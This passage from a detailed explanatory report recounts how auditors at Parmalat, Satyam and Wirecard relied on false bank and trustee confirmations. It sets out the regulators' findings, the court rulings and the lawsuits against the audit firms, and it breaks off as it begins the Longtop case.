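Grant Thornton's international network expelled the Italian firm, which changed its name to Italaudit. In December 2008 a Milan court fined Italaudit €240,000 and confiscated another €455,000, according to JURIST's *Parmalat and Bank of America reach $100 million settlement*. The same court sentenced Tanzi to ten years in prison and acquitted three former Bank of America employees.

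Enrico Bondi, who replaced Tanzi in December 2003 and ran the company through its bankruptcy, tried to recover far more. *Parmalat points finger at banks* reports that he sued Grant Thornton and Deloitte for up to $10 billion. He separately sued Bank of America for $10 billion. He argued that they had known about the fraud or helped conceal it. The bank countersued, accusing Parmalat of fraud and of trying to shift the blame, and settled in July 2009 for $100 million.

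After that settlement, Judge Lewis Kaplan in Manhattan dismissed three further suits against Grant Thornton and Bank of America. According to Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed*, Bondi's side argued that Tanzi's circle had looted Parmalat with the defendants' help, making the company a victim of its own managers. Kaplan answered that the false accounts had let Parmalat raise millions of euros and spend them on its business, even if some managers also meant to steal part of the money. The fraud therefore counted as the company's own, and Parmalat could not collect damages for it from others. This was a trial court's decision and was open to appeal. Its reasoning did not depend on whether the auditors had known the letter was false.

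Storelli thought Bondi had a weak case against Deloitte, because the executives had apparently designed Bonlat to deceive the firm and because Deloitte's refusal in October 2003 helped to expose the fraud. He was more critical of how large accounting firms organise themselves. A partner with only one client loses his livelihood if that client leaves, so he has a strong motive to accept a doubtful answer. Colleagues abroad do not share that motive, but at Deloitte they could not overrule the Milan office. In court, Deloitte's international organisation argued that its national firms were legally separate and that the Italian firm alone was responsible for the audit. But when the Italian firm was seeking Parmalat's business, it had presented itself as part of a single international firm that could handle a complex multinational's finances.

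## Satyam, 2001 to 2009: bank confirmations sent and returned by the company

Satyam Computer Services was an Indian information technology company with shares traded in India and New York. On January 7, 2009, its founder and chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, confessed in an email to the country's stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), that nearly all of the company's cash was fictitious. The books showed ₹5,361 crore of cash and bank balances at the end of September 2008, and Raju wrote that ₹5,040 crore of it did not exist. A crore is ten million, so the false balance was 50.4 billion rupees, or about $1 billion. Satyam's share price fell from ₹178.95 to a low of ₹41.05 that day.

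Raju said the gap came from several years of inflated profits. For the quarter ending September 2008, Satyam had reported revenue of ₹2,700 crore and an operating profit of ₹649 crore. Raju gave the true figures as ₹2,112 crore and ₹61 crore. Both reported figures were ₹588 crore too high, and he said the invented cash had grown by the same amount that quarter.

Satyam's auditor since 2000 was Price Waterhouse, the name used by a group of Indian firms in the PricewaterhouseCoopers network. Like Parmalat's auditors, its staff relied on false bank letters. But some of Satyam's banks had also sent the auditors the true balances directly. The fullest account is SEBI's *Order Under Sections 11(1), 11(4) and 11B*, issued in January 2018. It contains the charges SEBI's investigators brought against the auditors and the findings of G. Mahalingam, the SEBI board member who decided the case and rejected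 several of the charges.

### How the false documents supported one another

Satyam billed its customers through an invoicing program, and staff transferred the invoices to the accounting software, which recorded them as revenue. For a genuine invoice, other systems first gave the project a number, logged the hours worked and calculated the bill. The invoicing program also accepted data directly from an Excel spreadsheet for urgent cases, and the fraudsters used this shortcut to enter invoices that didn't correspond to any project.

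SEBI counted 7,561 of these invoices between April 2003 and September 2008. The SEC counted over 6,000 in its order against the audit firms. The figures are probably consistent, because the SEC was describing invoices that reached the company's general ledger, and SEBI found that 6,603 of the 7,561 did. They added about ₹4,747 crore to reported sales.

A growing number of old unpaid invoices would have looked odd, so Satyam's records showed payments for 5,889 of the false invoices. To show the money reaching a bank, Satyam's managers produced false monthly statements, with extra receipts added, for its current account at the New York branch of Bank of Baroda. SEBI's *Order in the matter of SCSL*, which concerns company officials, describes the same sequence, with the monthly bank statements based on the false invoices and receipts. Most of the supposed cash was in fixed deposits, which earn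 interest for a set term, at five other banks. As proof, Satyam held forged deposit receipts, the certificates a bank issues when it accepts a deposit.

These documents agreed with one another. Price Waterhouse's staff checked invoices against bank statements to see whether customers had paid. They traced the fixed deposits to the statements for the account that had supposedly funded them, and compared the deposit receipts with Satyam's own list of deposits. These are ordinary audit steps, but Satyam supplied all the documents the staff compared.

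The auditors also wrote to some customers. For September 2006 and September 2007, they sent 38 requests that called for an answer and received one reply. For March 2007, they sent 15 requests of a weaker kind, which ask the customer to write back only if it disagrees, and received no replies. The audit team then stopped writing to customers because so few responded. Instead, it checked whether customers had paid later, using bank statements that Satyam provided.

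### Who sent the requests

At the end of September 2008, 62.5% of Satyam's reported cash was in the fixed deposits and another 33.5% in the New York account. Reliable answers from six banks would therefore have covered 96% of the cash, which made up about 70% of the company's total assets.

In its first reply to SEBI, in August 2009, Price Waterhouse described how it confirmed the deposits. Each quarter, a manager on the audit team signed a request on the firm's letterhead, addressed to the bank branch that supposedly held the deposit. Satyam then sent the request to the bank, with a cover letter giving its consent. The Indian standard of the time and Price Waterhouse's own manual both prohibited the company from sending the request, as today's American rule does. The manual warned that a client might withhold or manipulate the answers.

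The PCAOB (2011) found that the two firms responsible for the Satyam audits had also departed from their own audit plan by relying on management both to send the confirmation requests and to return the banks' supposed replies. The SEC (2011) found the same practice in audits of the network's other Indian clients. Staff "routinely relinquished control of the delivery and receipt of cash confirmations" and rarely followed up with the banks, and the firms' internal quality reviews missed this for years. Satyam's managers may not have needed to trick the auditors to get the letters, since these firms normally handed them to the client.

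Even so, some true replies reached the auditors. SEBI's investigators listed direct replies from the five deposit banks in 13 of 30 possible cases over the six quarters to September 2008. HSBC and BNP Paribas each replied in five of the six quarters, and the other three banks once each. The order does not explain why Satyam allowed these replies. One possibility is that the company also had genuine accounts at some of these banks and expected the auditors to want letters about them.

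### The account in New York

Two tables in the SEBI order show the false balances at the end of September 2008 by comparing Satyam's books with what the banks later told the regulator. A third table records whether each of the five deposit banks had written directly to the auditors for that quarter.

| Bank | Satyam's books (₹ crore) | Bank's own figure (₹ crore) | Direct reply to the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
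| Bank of Baroda, New York (current account) | 1,782.60 | 50.72 | No |
| HSBC (fixed deposits) | 798.95 | Nil | Yes |
| ICICI (fixed deposits) | 725.30 | Nil | No |
| HDFC (fixed deposits) | 704.16 | Nil | No |
| Citibank (fixed deposits) | 613.32 | 1.32 | No |
| BNP Paribas (fixed deposits) | 476.64 | 8.64 | Yes |

Price Waterhouse audited Satyam's New York account at Bank of Baroda for 34 quarters. It had confirmations on file for only 12, all of which had come through Satyam. Bank of Baroda told SEBI it had never received a request from the auditors, and Price Waterhouse could not produce a copy of one. Yet the firm had written directly to other banks where Satyam had little or no money.

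Siva Prasad, a manager on the audit until 2005, testified that the team first wrote to the New York branch using the usual Indian form, got no answer, and then switched to a form approved by American bankers. He named Radha Raju, a Satyam employee in New Jersey, as the person who dealt with the bank. Srinivas Talluri, the partner who signed the last audits, submitted papers showing that Radha Raju wrote to the bank for a confirmation, gave a fax number for the reply, and forwarded what she received to Satyam officials in India. Satyam therefore controlled every step of the confirmation process except what the bank wrote.

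SEBI's investigators said the confirmations on file were photocopies of emails with false seals and signatures. Talluri produced a handwriting expert's report, which he said showed that the figures and signatures matched those on letters SEBI had obtained from the bank. This is hard to reconcile with the enormous gap between the bank's balance and the books. Mahalingam did not resolve the point. He thought it more important that the auditors had skipped the procedures that would have exposed the fraud.

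The investigators also claimed that Satyam received two sets of statements for this account. Daily statements showing the true balance arrived by email, and staff printed and filed them in the accounts department. Monthly statements showing the extra receipts came by internal courier from the chairman's office. Staff used the monthly statements to close the books and gave them to the auditors.

The investigators said the auditors knew about the daily statements and ignored them. Price Waterhouse denied this and argued that the documents in question covered whole months and were not on the bank's letterhead. Mahalingam accepted that the evidence did not prove that the auditors knew about the daily statements. He also dropped a charge that they should have checked the balances through online banking, as they did for some other clients, because there was no evidence that they could have done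 so for these accounts. He still faulted them for never getting a statement directly from the bank.

### Two letters from one bank

The evidence on the fixed deposits is more damaging, because here Price Waterhouse agreed that it had received the banks' own letters. For September 2008, BNP Paribas confirmed ₹8.64 crore directly to the auditors. The auditors also had a letter on the bank's letterhead, delivered by Satyam, which confirmed ₹468 crore. They added the two figures and got ₹476.64 crore, exactly the amount in Satyam's books. They apparently did the same for other banks.

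SEBI's investigators accused the auditors of ignoring the direct letters. Price Waterhouse replied that it had used both these and the letters returned through Satyam. It said it had seen no conflict between them because it assumed that they came from different branches and covered different types of deposit. This assumption was somewhat plausible, because the team had addressed its requests to particular branches, and the books included the genuine ₹8.64 crore, so the bank's letter matched part of them.

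But the investigators described the direct replies as covering all of Satyam's accounts at each bank, with no sign that the figures were partial. If that is right, BNP Paribas had told the auditors that Satyam had ₹8.64 crore there in total, and the letter for ₹468 crore had to be false. The auditors could not settle this by checking that the two amounts added up to the balance in the books, because whoever forged the letter presumably knew that balance and could choose a figure to make up the difference. They had to ask BNP Paribas whether ₹8.64 crore was the total.

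HSBC's direct reply should have raised the same question. The bank later told SEBI that it held no fixed deposits for Satyam at that date, while Satyam's books showed almost ₹799 crore.

The letters from Satyam also had visible defects. They gave a single total for each bank, although the auditors had asked for details of each account and Satyam claimed more than 20 deposits at each of the five banks. One letter from ICICI did not mention Satyam. Mahalingam added that the firm had no earlier example of direct replies from more than one branch of the same bank, so its experience did not support the theory about branches.

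M.N.V. Gayatri, who worked on the audit until June 2007, testified that the auditors had asked Satyam officials why other bank branches were not replying directly, but that "this was not pursued". The team accepted the deposit receipts and letters that Satyam supplied, although it could have asked the banks.

Equity Funding's false bank and Parmalat's forged letter deceived the auditors because nothing from the real bank reached them before they approved the accounts. Satyam's management did not fully control the confirmation process, so true replies did reach the auditors, but these still did not expose the fraud. Sending the requests directly would probably have helped, since the banks would have had more chances to answer. But a direct reply protects an auditor only if the auditor trusts it more than a conflicting document from the company. Price Waterhouse gave the two letters equal weight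 and looked for an explanation that fit both.

### Other warnings

The auditors may also have had a way to check the false invoices. In December 2005 Satyam emailed them a link to a billing database, with an administrator's login. Price Waterhouse said the login opened only a test copy and that nobody had shown its staff used it. Most of the access logs no longer existed when the investigation began. Mahalingam thought the auditors could have used the login to trace invoices back to projects, or demanded fuller access. Instead they checked sales against Excel lists supplied by Satyam.

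Talluri pointed out that the team's samples included some of the false invoices, and argued that he would have kept them out if he had known about the fraud. This is a reasonable argument for his honesty, but it also means that the team examined false invoices and passed them. Mahalingam agreed that they looked just like real ones; the only sign that they were false was that the project records were missing.

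Satyam's internal auditors had noticed that the invoicing program and the accounting records did not match, and said so in reports on three large customers. Price Waterhouse said it had not known of these reports.

On December 23, 2008, an independent director forwarded an email, apparently from a whistleblower, to S. Gopalakrishnan, the partner who had signed the audits until 2007. The email described the false invoices and inflated bank balances. The director asked for possible solutions by the audit committee's meeting on December 29. The company called off the meeting, and Raju confessed on January 7, 2009. Mahalingam found that the auditors had not responded to the email as prudent auditors would.

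### The auditors' defence

Price Waterhouse argued that it had followed accepted practice and that Satyam's managers had deceived it. Its main check on the deposits was to inspect the receipts in person, as guidance from the Indian accountants' institute recommended, and it treated the bank letters as extra assurance. Auditors could use their judgment about whether to seek confirmations. The letters had the right letterhead and signatures, banks used no standard form, and many were slow to answer auditors. Satyam also had a good reputation, and other successful software companies held similar amounts of cash. The firm cited a Bombay High Court decision that auditors are not liable for missing an ingenious fraud when nothing arouses their suspicion.

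These arguments are partly persuasive. Mahalingam accepted that banks replied in different formats, so an unusual layout alone proved little. Banks may also have been slow to reply, but the standard required auditors to chase missing replies before turning to other evidence, and Price Waterhouse could not show that it had followed up with a bank even once.

The argument that nothing looked suspicious is weaker. Mahalingam replied that the auditors had seen nothing suspicious because they had compared Satyam's records only with other Satyam records. This is an overstatement for the deposits, because the auditors also had letters from the banks. But those letters make the defence harder to accept, because an auditor with two different figures from the same bank has a reason to ask questions, even if both letters look genuine.

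### Penalties, the ban and the appeals

In April 2011, five Indian firms in the network settled with both American regulators. They agreed to pay $6 million to the SEC, and two of them agreed to pay another $1.5 million to the PCAOB. The firms neither admitted nor denied the PCAOB's findings. They accepted an independent monitor and agreed not to take on new American clients for six months. Satyam paid the SEC a separate $10 million penalty. In their announcements, the regulators blamed the firms for poor audits and poor quality control but did not accuse the auditors of joining in the fraud.

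Indian authorities brought criminal charges against former Satyam officials and the two audit partners. The trial ended in 2015 with a seven-year prison sentence for Raju, according to Daily Sabah (2018). Separately, the Indian accountants' institute found Gopalakrishnan guilty of professional misconduct and struck him off its register in 2012.

SEBI's case against the auditors took nine years, partly because of a long court dispute over their right to cross-examine witnesses. When Mahalingam decided it in January 2018, he went further than the American regulators and inferred that the auditors had been involved in the fraud. He had no direct proof that they had conspired with Raju, but he reasoned that their omissions were too serious and had lasted too long to be mere negligence.

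He barred firms using the Price Waterhouse name from auditing listed companies in India for two years, and the two partners for three. He also ordered the Bangalore firm and the partners to give up ₹13.09 crore in fees, plus interest at 12% a year. According to BloombergQuint's *Price Waterhouse ‘Confident’ Of Getting Stay On SEBI Order* (2018), Price Waterhouse insisted there had been "no intentional wrong doing".

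In September 2019, the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, overturned the ban. According to The Hindu, the tribunal said SEBI's order contained "not even a whisper of a finding" of connivance or knowledge. But Mahalingam had written that he inferred the auditors' involvement, so the tribunal was presumably objecting that he had no evidence for it. According to NDTV's *Tribunal Quashes 2 Year Sebi Ban on PwC in Satyam Scam*, the tribunal held that negligent auditing could not prove fraud and that only the accountants' institute could discipline its members. It still allowed SEBI to recover part of the fees. The tribunal did not have to find the audits adequate to reach any of these conclusions.

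SEBI appealed, and in November 2019 the Supreme Court suspended the tribunal's remarks that the regulator had no power to bar auditors (Modak, *PwC-Satyam case*). The stay restored that power for the time being but did not decide whether Price Waterhouse had been complicit or only careless.

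## Wirecard, 2015 to 2020: a trustee that confirmed money it did not hold

Wirecard was a payments company based near Munich that processed card transactions for merchants. According to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, the company admitted on June 18, 2020, that €1.9 billion was missing from trustee accounts in Asia, and it collapsed a week later. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts since 2009.

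Satyam's auditors generally let the company send their confirmation requests and collect the replies. EY wrote to the trustee that supposedly held Wirecard's money and received some of the answers directly, as an auditor should. But according to the main prosecution witness in the Munich criminal trial, a Wirecard manager had produced the documents that the trustee sent to EY.

### Revenue and cash in other people's accounts

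Wirecard had no licence to process payments in some Asian countries. It claimed to do business there through partner companies, which is called third-party acquiring (an acquirer handles card payments for merchants). Supposedly, Wirecard found the merchants, the partners processed the payments, and Wirecard received a commission. Most of this business went through three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). On paper, third-party acquiring brought in half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit.

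The commissions never reached Wirecard's own bank accounts. The company said that from 2015 they went into escrow accounts in Singapore, where a trustee held the money on its behalf. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, writes that the accounts were supposedly for settling balances between Wirecard and its partners. Wirecard also presented the money as security for the partners, who could recover their losses from it if a merchant went bankrupt and they had to refund its customers. Card processors often hold back a reserve for this reason, so the arrangement was not absurd in itself.

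Wirecard's arrangement left an auditor with very little to check. In an ordinary sale, the customer's payment eventually appears in the company's bank account, and the auditor can ask the bank about it. At Wirecard, the evidence for the revenue was what the partners said they had processed, and the evidence for the cash was what the trustee said it held.

### The true answer of March 2016

At the end of 2015, Wirecard's accounts included about €150 million in escrow accounts overseen by Citadelle Corporate Services, a Singapore firm. EY wrote to Citadelle in February and March 2016, asking it to confirm the balances for the whole group and break them down by company. The Financial Times reconstructed what followed from internal documents and trial testimony, in an investigation carried by The Irish Times.

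In late March, Citadelle's director, Shan Rajaratnam, replied in writing that his firm had held no money for Wirecard or any of its subsidiaries on December 31, 2015. This was true. The Financial Times attributes the reply to poor coordination between people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich, where apparently nobody had made sure Rajaratnam knew what to write.

On March 29, EY emailed Wirecard to ask for clarification. Stephan von Erffa, the head of accounting, replied that Citadelle had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash". He added that EY would surely receive a second confirmation, because Citadelle always handled these requests in two departments. The same day, Citadelle emailed Wirecard that it did hold the €150 million. It also confirmed this to EY, according to people familiar with the exchange.

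Von Erffa's explanation seems unlikely, because EY had asked Citadelle about Wirecard's balances and Rajaratnam had no obvious reason to answer about anything else. A charitable auditor could still have found some sense in it, since Rajaratnam had written about money "in our accounts" and a trustee keeps its own money separate from its clients'. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

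EY's larger mistake was to take the question to Wirecard, because that told the company that the confirmation had failed and gave it a chance to get a better answer from the trustee. The second confirmation would have arrived as von Erffa had predicted even if someone at Wirecard had told Citadelle what to write, though it may have seemed to support him. EY could have asked Rajaratnam directly what he had meant, where any trustee money was, and whether he would have the bank write to EY.

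The emails were either shown in court by prosecutors or reviewed by the Financial Times, but our knowledge of events inside Wirecard comes mainly from the testimony of Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran its Dubai business and has largely admitted the charges against him. He testified that Citadelle's first reply "caused a lot of action" because it risked exposing the fraud, and that von Erffa was asked to solve the problem. Von Erffa is on trial with him and denies taking part.

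Satyam's auditors received low balances directly from banks and added them to the higher figures the company supplied. EY at least noticed the contradiction at Wirecard and asked about it. If EY had stuck to Rajaratnam's first answer, the shortfall in the accounts would have been about €150 million, but by June 2020 it was almost thirteen times as large.

### Who wrote the later replies

For the 2016 to 2018 audits, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee, according to Financial Times sources whom Kahn cites. Bellenhaus told the Munich judges that in the years after 2016 he made false bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name. The documents went to Citadelle, which sent them to EY.

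Police in Singapore announced 14 charges against Rajaratnam for falsifying documents and sharing them with Wirecard and EY. They said the documents showed large sums in Citadelle's escrow accounts at various dates between 2015 and 2017, although Citadelle had no such accounts or balances at the time. This supports Bellenhaus on the main point, that Citadelle's confirmations were false. It does not establish who wrote them, and Bellenhaus, as a defendant testifying for the prosecution, has an interest in helping it. The Munich court had not given a verdict by early December 2026, so his account of the forgeries was still only testimony.

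Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, gave the German parliament a copy of a 2016 balance confirmation from Citadelle with "recognisably manipulated signatures", in the words of a paper published by the Bundestag. The parliamentary committee investigating the collapse asked its experts whether EY had an electronic version in which it could have noticed the manipulation. A printout or flat scan may hide a pasted signature that the original file would reveal.

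If Bellenhaus is right, the usual precautions for confirmations would have been of little use. Even if EY had looked up Citadelle's address independently, posted the request itself and received the answer directly from Citadelle's director, the figure would still have come from Wirecard. A search of share registers would not have revealed the kind of link that existed at Equity Funding, which owned its custodian bank, because Citadelle was a separate business with a real office and director.

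EY could have learned more by asking how Citadelle knew the figure. A trustee does not keep the ledger of the bank where it deposits its clients' money. It can read the bank's statement and pass on the number, so its confirmation is only as reliable as that statement. Bellenhaus said he created the statements in this case himself.

### The bank in Singapore

Wirecard said the Singapore escrow accounts were at OCBC, a large local bank. OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. According to the Financial Times' sources, EY had gone three years without asking the bank about the accounts. A senior auditor at a competing firm told the newspaper that checking bank balances was "equivalent to day-one training at audit school".

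EY has replied that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. This argument has some merit, because the account holder was supposedly Citadelle and Wirecard could not have given the bank the usual consent by itself.

EY could have asked Citadelle to authorise OCBC to report the balance. A trustee with a genuine account would have had little reason to refuse its client's auditor. If Citadelle had refused, EY would have known that it could not verify the money and could have refused to approve the accounts. If Citadelle had agreed, the conspirators would have had to forge an answer from OCBC as well, or find someone inside the bank to write one.

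A request in 2017 might still not have exposed the fraud. Wirecard might have claimed, as it eventually did, that the money had moved to another bank. But it would have had to invent a new story each time the auditors came close to checking a bank's ledger.

### What the Wambach report found

In 2021 a German parliamentary committee appointed a team led by Martin Wambach, of the audit firm Rödl & Partner, to examine EY's work. The team reviewed 90 gigabytes of data, including 40,000 emails. Its report (Rödl & Partner, 2021) has separate chapters on the quality of the balance confirmations and on how EY dealt with signs of fraud. According to the Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, the team concluded that in the 2014 to 2016 audits EY missed indicators of fraud, did not fully apply professional guidelines, and accepted executives' verbal assurances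 on key questions.

An addendum on the 2018 audit examined whether the Asian revenue existed. Wambach found that the Wirecard data EY used was not detailed enough to check individual transactions. EY appeared to have verified the revenue only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee. These documents contained inconsistencies that could have alerted EY.

Both kinds of confirmation came from outside Wirecard, and in an honest business they would have supported each other. If a partner says it paid the trustee €10 million in commission owed to Wirecard, and the trustee reports receiving €10 million, an auditor has two sources for the payment. But anyone able to dictate both letters can make the numbers match. According to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026), Bellenhaus played a central part in building a network of sham companies through which Wirecard recorded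 nonexistent revenue. If the same people supplied the partners' figures and the trustee's, the auditor had only one source.

Wambach thought EY should have examined the computer systems that supposedly processed the payments. EY did not audit these systems completely and consistently at two of the partners, Senjo and Al Alam. In its addendum, Rödl & Partner criticises EY for not sufficiently verifying the transaction volume from the most important merchant at a third partner, PayEasy, and for not reconciling the other merchants' figures.

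The audit file for 2018 contained evidence from test purchases, in which someone buys a product from a merchant's website to see how the payment is handled. The addendum notes irregularities in this evidence. Even flawless test purchases would have had limited value, because Wirecard's claim depended on the volume of payments. A test purchase can show that a shop takes cards through a particular processor, but not that thousands of other customers paid the same way.

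The investigators also looked at an earlier warning from a whistleblower, who had alleged that Wirecard staff in India manipulated accounts and tried to bribe an auditor. Wirecard's board ordered an investigation, Project Ring, and a separate anti-fraud team at EY carried it out. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released* reports that one of Wambach's findings concerned how EY handled Project Ring's interim results in March 2017, just before its opinion on the 2016 accounts was due. EY approved those accounts without qualification. At Parmalat, Deloitte's Milan office had set aside doubts from colleagues abroad, whereas EY's own anti-fraud specialists were investigating Wirecard while EY audited it.

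When the findings on the 2018 audit leaked, EY said it had not received a copy and could not comment. It has maintained that its German auditors worked "professionally, to the best of their knowledge and in good faith".

### What KPMG could not obtain

After press reports, led by the Financial Times, accused Wirecard of accounting fraud, the company hired KPMG, another large accounting firm, for a special investigation. KPMG examined whether the revenue from the Asian partners existed, who the partners and trustees were, and what evidence there was of payments into the escrow accounts. The investigation took about six months, and Wirecard published the report in late April 2020.

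KPMG could not establish that the transactions recorded for 2016 to 2018 had taken place. It complained that original documents, including bank records, were missing and that material took a long time to arrive, according to NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*. Wirecard's third-party partners held the information KPMG needed and had not cooperated. KPMG also could not confirm the cash that had supposedly gone from Singapore to the Philippines.

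KPMG had reported a lack of evidence, not that the business was fictitious. But a real business processing billions of euros in payments would have left records at merchants, card networks, banks and the partners, and at least some of these should have been easy to produce once the company's reputation depended on them. EY saw a draft the day before publication. According to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*, EY warned Wirecard that, on paper, KPMG could not account for about half of the company's revenue and all of its operating profit, and was concerned that readers might misinterpret this without more context.

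Wirecard (2020) presented the outcome as a success, claiming that KPMG had proved beyond doubt the existence of 97% of the customers it examined, that a leading law firm supported the company's accounting for the partner business, and that EY had made this business a focus of its audits since 2017 without raising objections. These claims could all be true and still leave open whether the partner payments and the escrow money were real. A merchant can exist without having sent any payments through Wirecard's partners, and a legal opinion on how to record money in escrow assumes that the money exists. EY's approval was weaker evidence than it sounded, because EY had relied largely on documents supplied by Wirecard and its trustee and had never independently verified the company's claims.

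### The banks in the Philippines

In 2019, Wirecard said that the escrow money had moved from Singapore to the Philippines, and EY saw statements for the new accounts. A real transfer would have appeared in the ledgers of both the sending and receiving banks, so EY had two places to check.

While auditing the 2019 accounts, EY learned from the banks that the statements it had seen were spurious, and it refused to approve the accounts. On June 18, 2020, Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm where the €1.9 billion was and had reported "spurious balance confirmations". The next day, the two banks that supposedly held the money publicly denied that Wirecard was a customer. *A ‘rogue employee,’ forged signatures* (Batino, Barnert and Syed, 2020) quotes Nestor Tan, the chief executive of BDO Unibank, who blamed an employee for falsifying documents and forging bank officers' signatures. The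 other bank, the Bank of the Philippine Islands, was still investigating.

If Tan was right, an employee of a real bank had helped with the forgery, as happened at Longtop in China. An auditor who examined only the documents might have seen plausible letterheads and names. But the employee apparently could not change the bank's records, so the deception failed once the bank itself answered.

Wirecard could not survive the denials. Its lenders could call in up to €2 billion if it failed to publish audited accounts by June 19, and Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated that without the missing money it had about €220 million in available cash. The company had been worth €24.6 billion when it joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in September 2018. By the morning of June 19, its shares had fallen 71% in two days and its market value was about €3.4 billion.

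### EY's defence

EY called the case "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud, involving multiple parties around the world", and said that even the most robust audit might not uncover such a scheme. Auditing standards include a similar caveat about collusion, which applies to much of what happened. Citadelle appeared to be an independent third party. If its director knowingly sent false documents, EY's own requests went to a participant in the fraud, and an auditor has few ways to discover that from a letter.

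This defence works less well for the 2015 accounts. In March 2016 the supposed conspirator told EY the truth, and the fraud continued because EY accepted an explanation from Wirecard. The defence is also weak for the Singapore bank accounts in general. The fraud required help from the trustee and probably from the partners, but not from anyone at OCBC as long as EY never contacted the bank.

EY's critics differ over how serious its failures were. Wambach described poor audit work. Jaffé accused the firm of "long-standing systematic failure" and of knowingly breaching its duties, in a lawsuit described in BR24's *Klagen gegen EY im Wirecard-Bilanzskandal eingereicht*. He based his case partly on an expert opinion he commissioned from other auditors. As administrator, he has to recover money for Wirecard's creditors, and EY is one of the few parties able to pay, so he has reason to describe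 its conduct as harshly as the evidence allows. A dispute over the same distinction between poor work and deliberate wrongdoing brought the Satyam auditors before an appeals tribunal.

The audit regulator, Apas, agreed with the critics about the quality of EY's work. In 2023 it fined EY €500,000 and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other clients of public interest. Its review, published in April 2024, found "grave" and "repeated" violations of professional duties, according to PYMNTS. EY did not challenge the decision in court but said this did not mean it agreed with the findings.

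### The criminal trial

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with Bellenhaus and von Erffa. Prosecutors accuse them of inflating the accounts for years with invented revenue and put the damage at €3 billion. On the 298th day of the trial, in early December 2026, the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, discussed a timetable with the defence under which prosecutors would make their closing argument the following week and the verdict would follow on January 14, 2027. Further delays were possible, according to finanzen.at.

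Everyone at the trial accepts that there was fraud at Wirecard on a scale of billions, but they disagree about who committed it. Braun, who has been in custody since July 2020, says that the Asian business was real and that Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who fled in 2020, diverted its profits with accomplices and without Braun's knowledge. Jaffé rejects this in a report to creditors, which Hübner and Sims (2023) describe in *Wirecard-Insolvenzverwalter will 1,5 Mrd Euro von EY*. He argues that nobody could have diverted such a business without leaving a trace in the company, and that a careful search of its data found no evidence that Wirecard had ever referred merchants to the partners. Employees his staff interviewed could not remember any referrals either.

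In September 2026 Födisch said in court that there were "no indications whatsoever" that the partner business had existed, and that Braun's theory was not coherent. This strongly hints at how the judges see the evidence, but it is not a verdict. Citadelle's confirmation letters would be false even if Braun were right that the commissions were real, because the money would still have gone somewhere other than the Singapore escrow accounts.

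### The suits against EY

Jaffé sued EY in Stuttgart for €1.5 billion in December 2023. He said EY had refused to settle and that he had to sue before the end of the year to keep the claim from expiring. Two years later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on both sides' appeals in a separate dispute over access to EY's files (Bundesgerichtshof, *Urteil III ZR 438/23*, 2025). The court largely granted his demands for information and documents, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. The files could matter a great deal to an accusation that EY knowingly breached its duties, because they may show what its auditors noticed at the time.

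Shareholders have a harder time claiming against EY. A court in Munich had been hearing their claims through a model case, a procedure in which one plaintiff's suit settles questions common to thousands of others. In February 2025 the Bavarian Supreme Court excluded EY from the model case. The procedure covers false information given to the capital market, and the judges held that Wirecard's management, not EY, had published the accounts with the audit opinions attached. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* reported in October 2026 that the Federal Court of Justice had rejected all the shareholders' appeals.

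According to *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, the decision concerned procedure and did not clear EY. Shareholders can still sue EY individually over its audit work, but the lawyers say the Federal Court indicated that EY would be liable to them only if it had harmed them intentionally and in a way that offends good morals, a demanding standard in German law. The lawyers still welcomed the ruling because courts in Munich could now resume the individual suits that had been on hold during the model case. They call the evidence against EY overwhelming and hope to finish in 2027. Investors who had only registered a claim in the model case had three months to file their own suits.

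Lenders have sued EY too. One bank accuses it of breaching its duties, above all by approving Wirecard's accounts. A lower court suspended that suit to wait for the model case, but the Federal Court ruled that it should not have, according to the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026).

The shareholders have more reason to sue EY because they can expect almost nothing from Wirecard. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that investors deceived into buying Wirecard shares rank behind its ordinary creditors in the insolvency. The estate holds about €650 million, and Haufe's *Wirecard* notes that the ordinary creditors' claims alone far exceed it.

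## Longtop and Peregrine Financial, 2011 to 2012: how a second request exposed false bank replies

Wirecard's deception ended once EY heard from the banks that supposedly held the money. Smaller frauds at Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company, and Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, had ended in a similar way in 2011 and 2012. In both cases, the people checking the accounts had false written replies, apparently from a bank, that confirmed the company's figures. The truth came out when someone contacted the same bank in a different way.

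### Longtop: Deloitte returns to the banks

Longtop was worth about $1.08 billion when the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in its shares on May 17, 2011, according to the SEC's *Application for Order to Show Cause and for Order Requiring Compliance*. *The Audacity of Chinese Frauds*, a newspaper column by Norris (2011), noted that Deloitte's Chinese firm had approved Longtop's accounts for six straight years and was apparently close to approving a seventh. In a passage reproduced by China Digital Times, Norris added that Deloitte, unlike Satyam's auditors, had obtained its confirmations directly from the banks.

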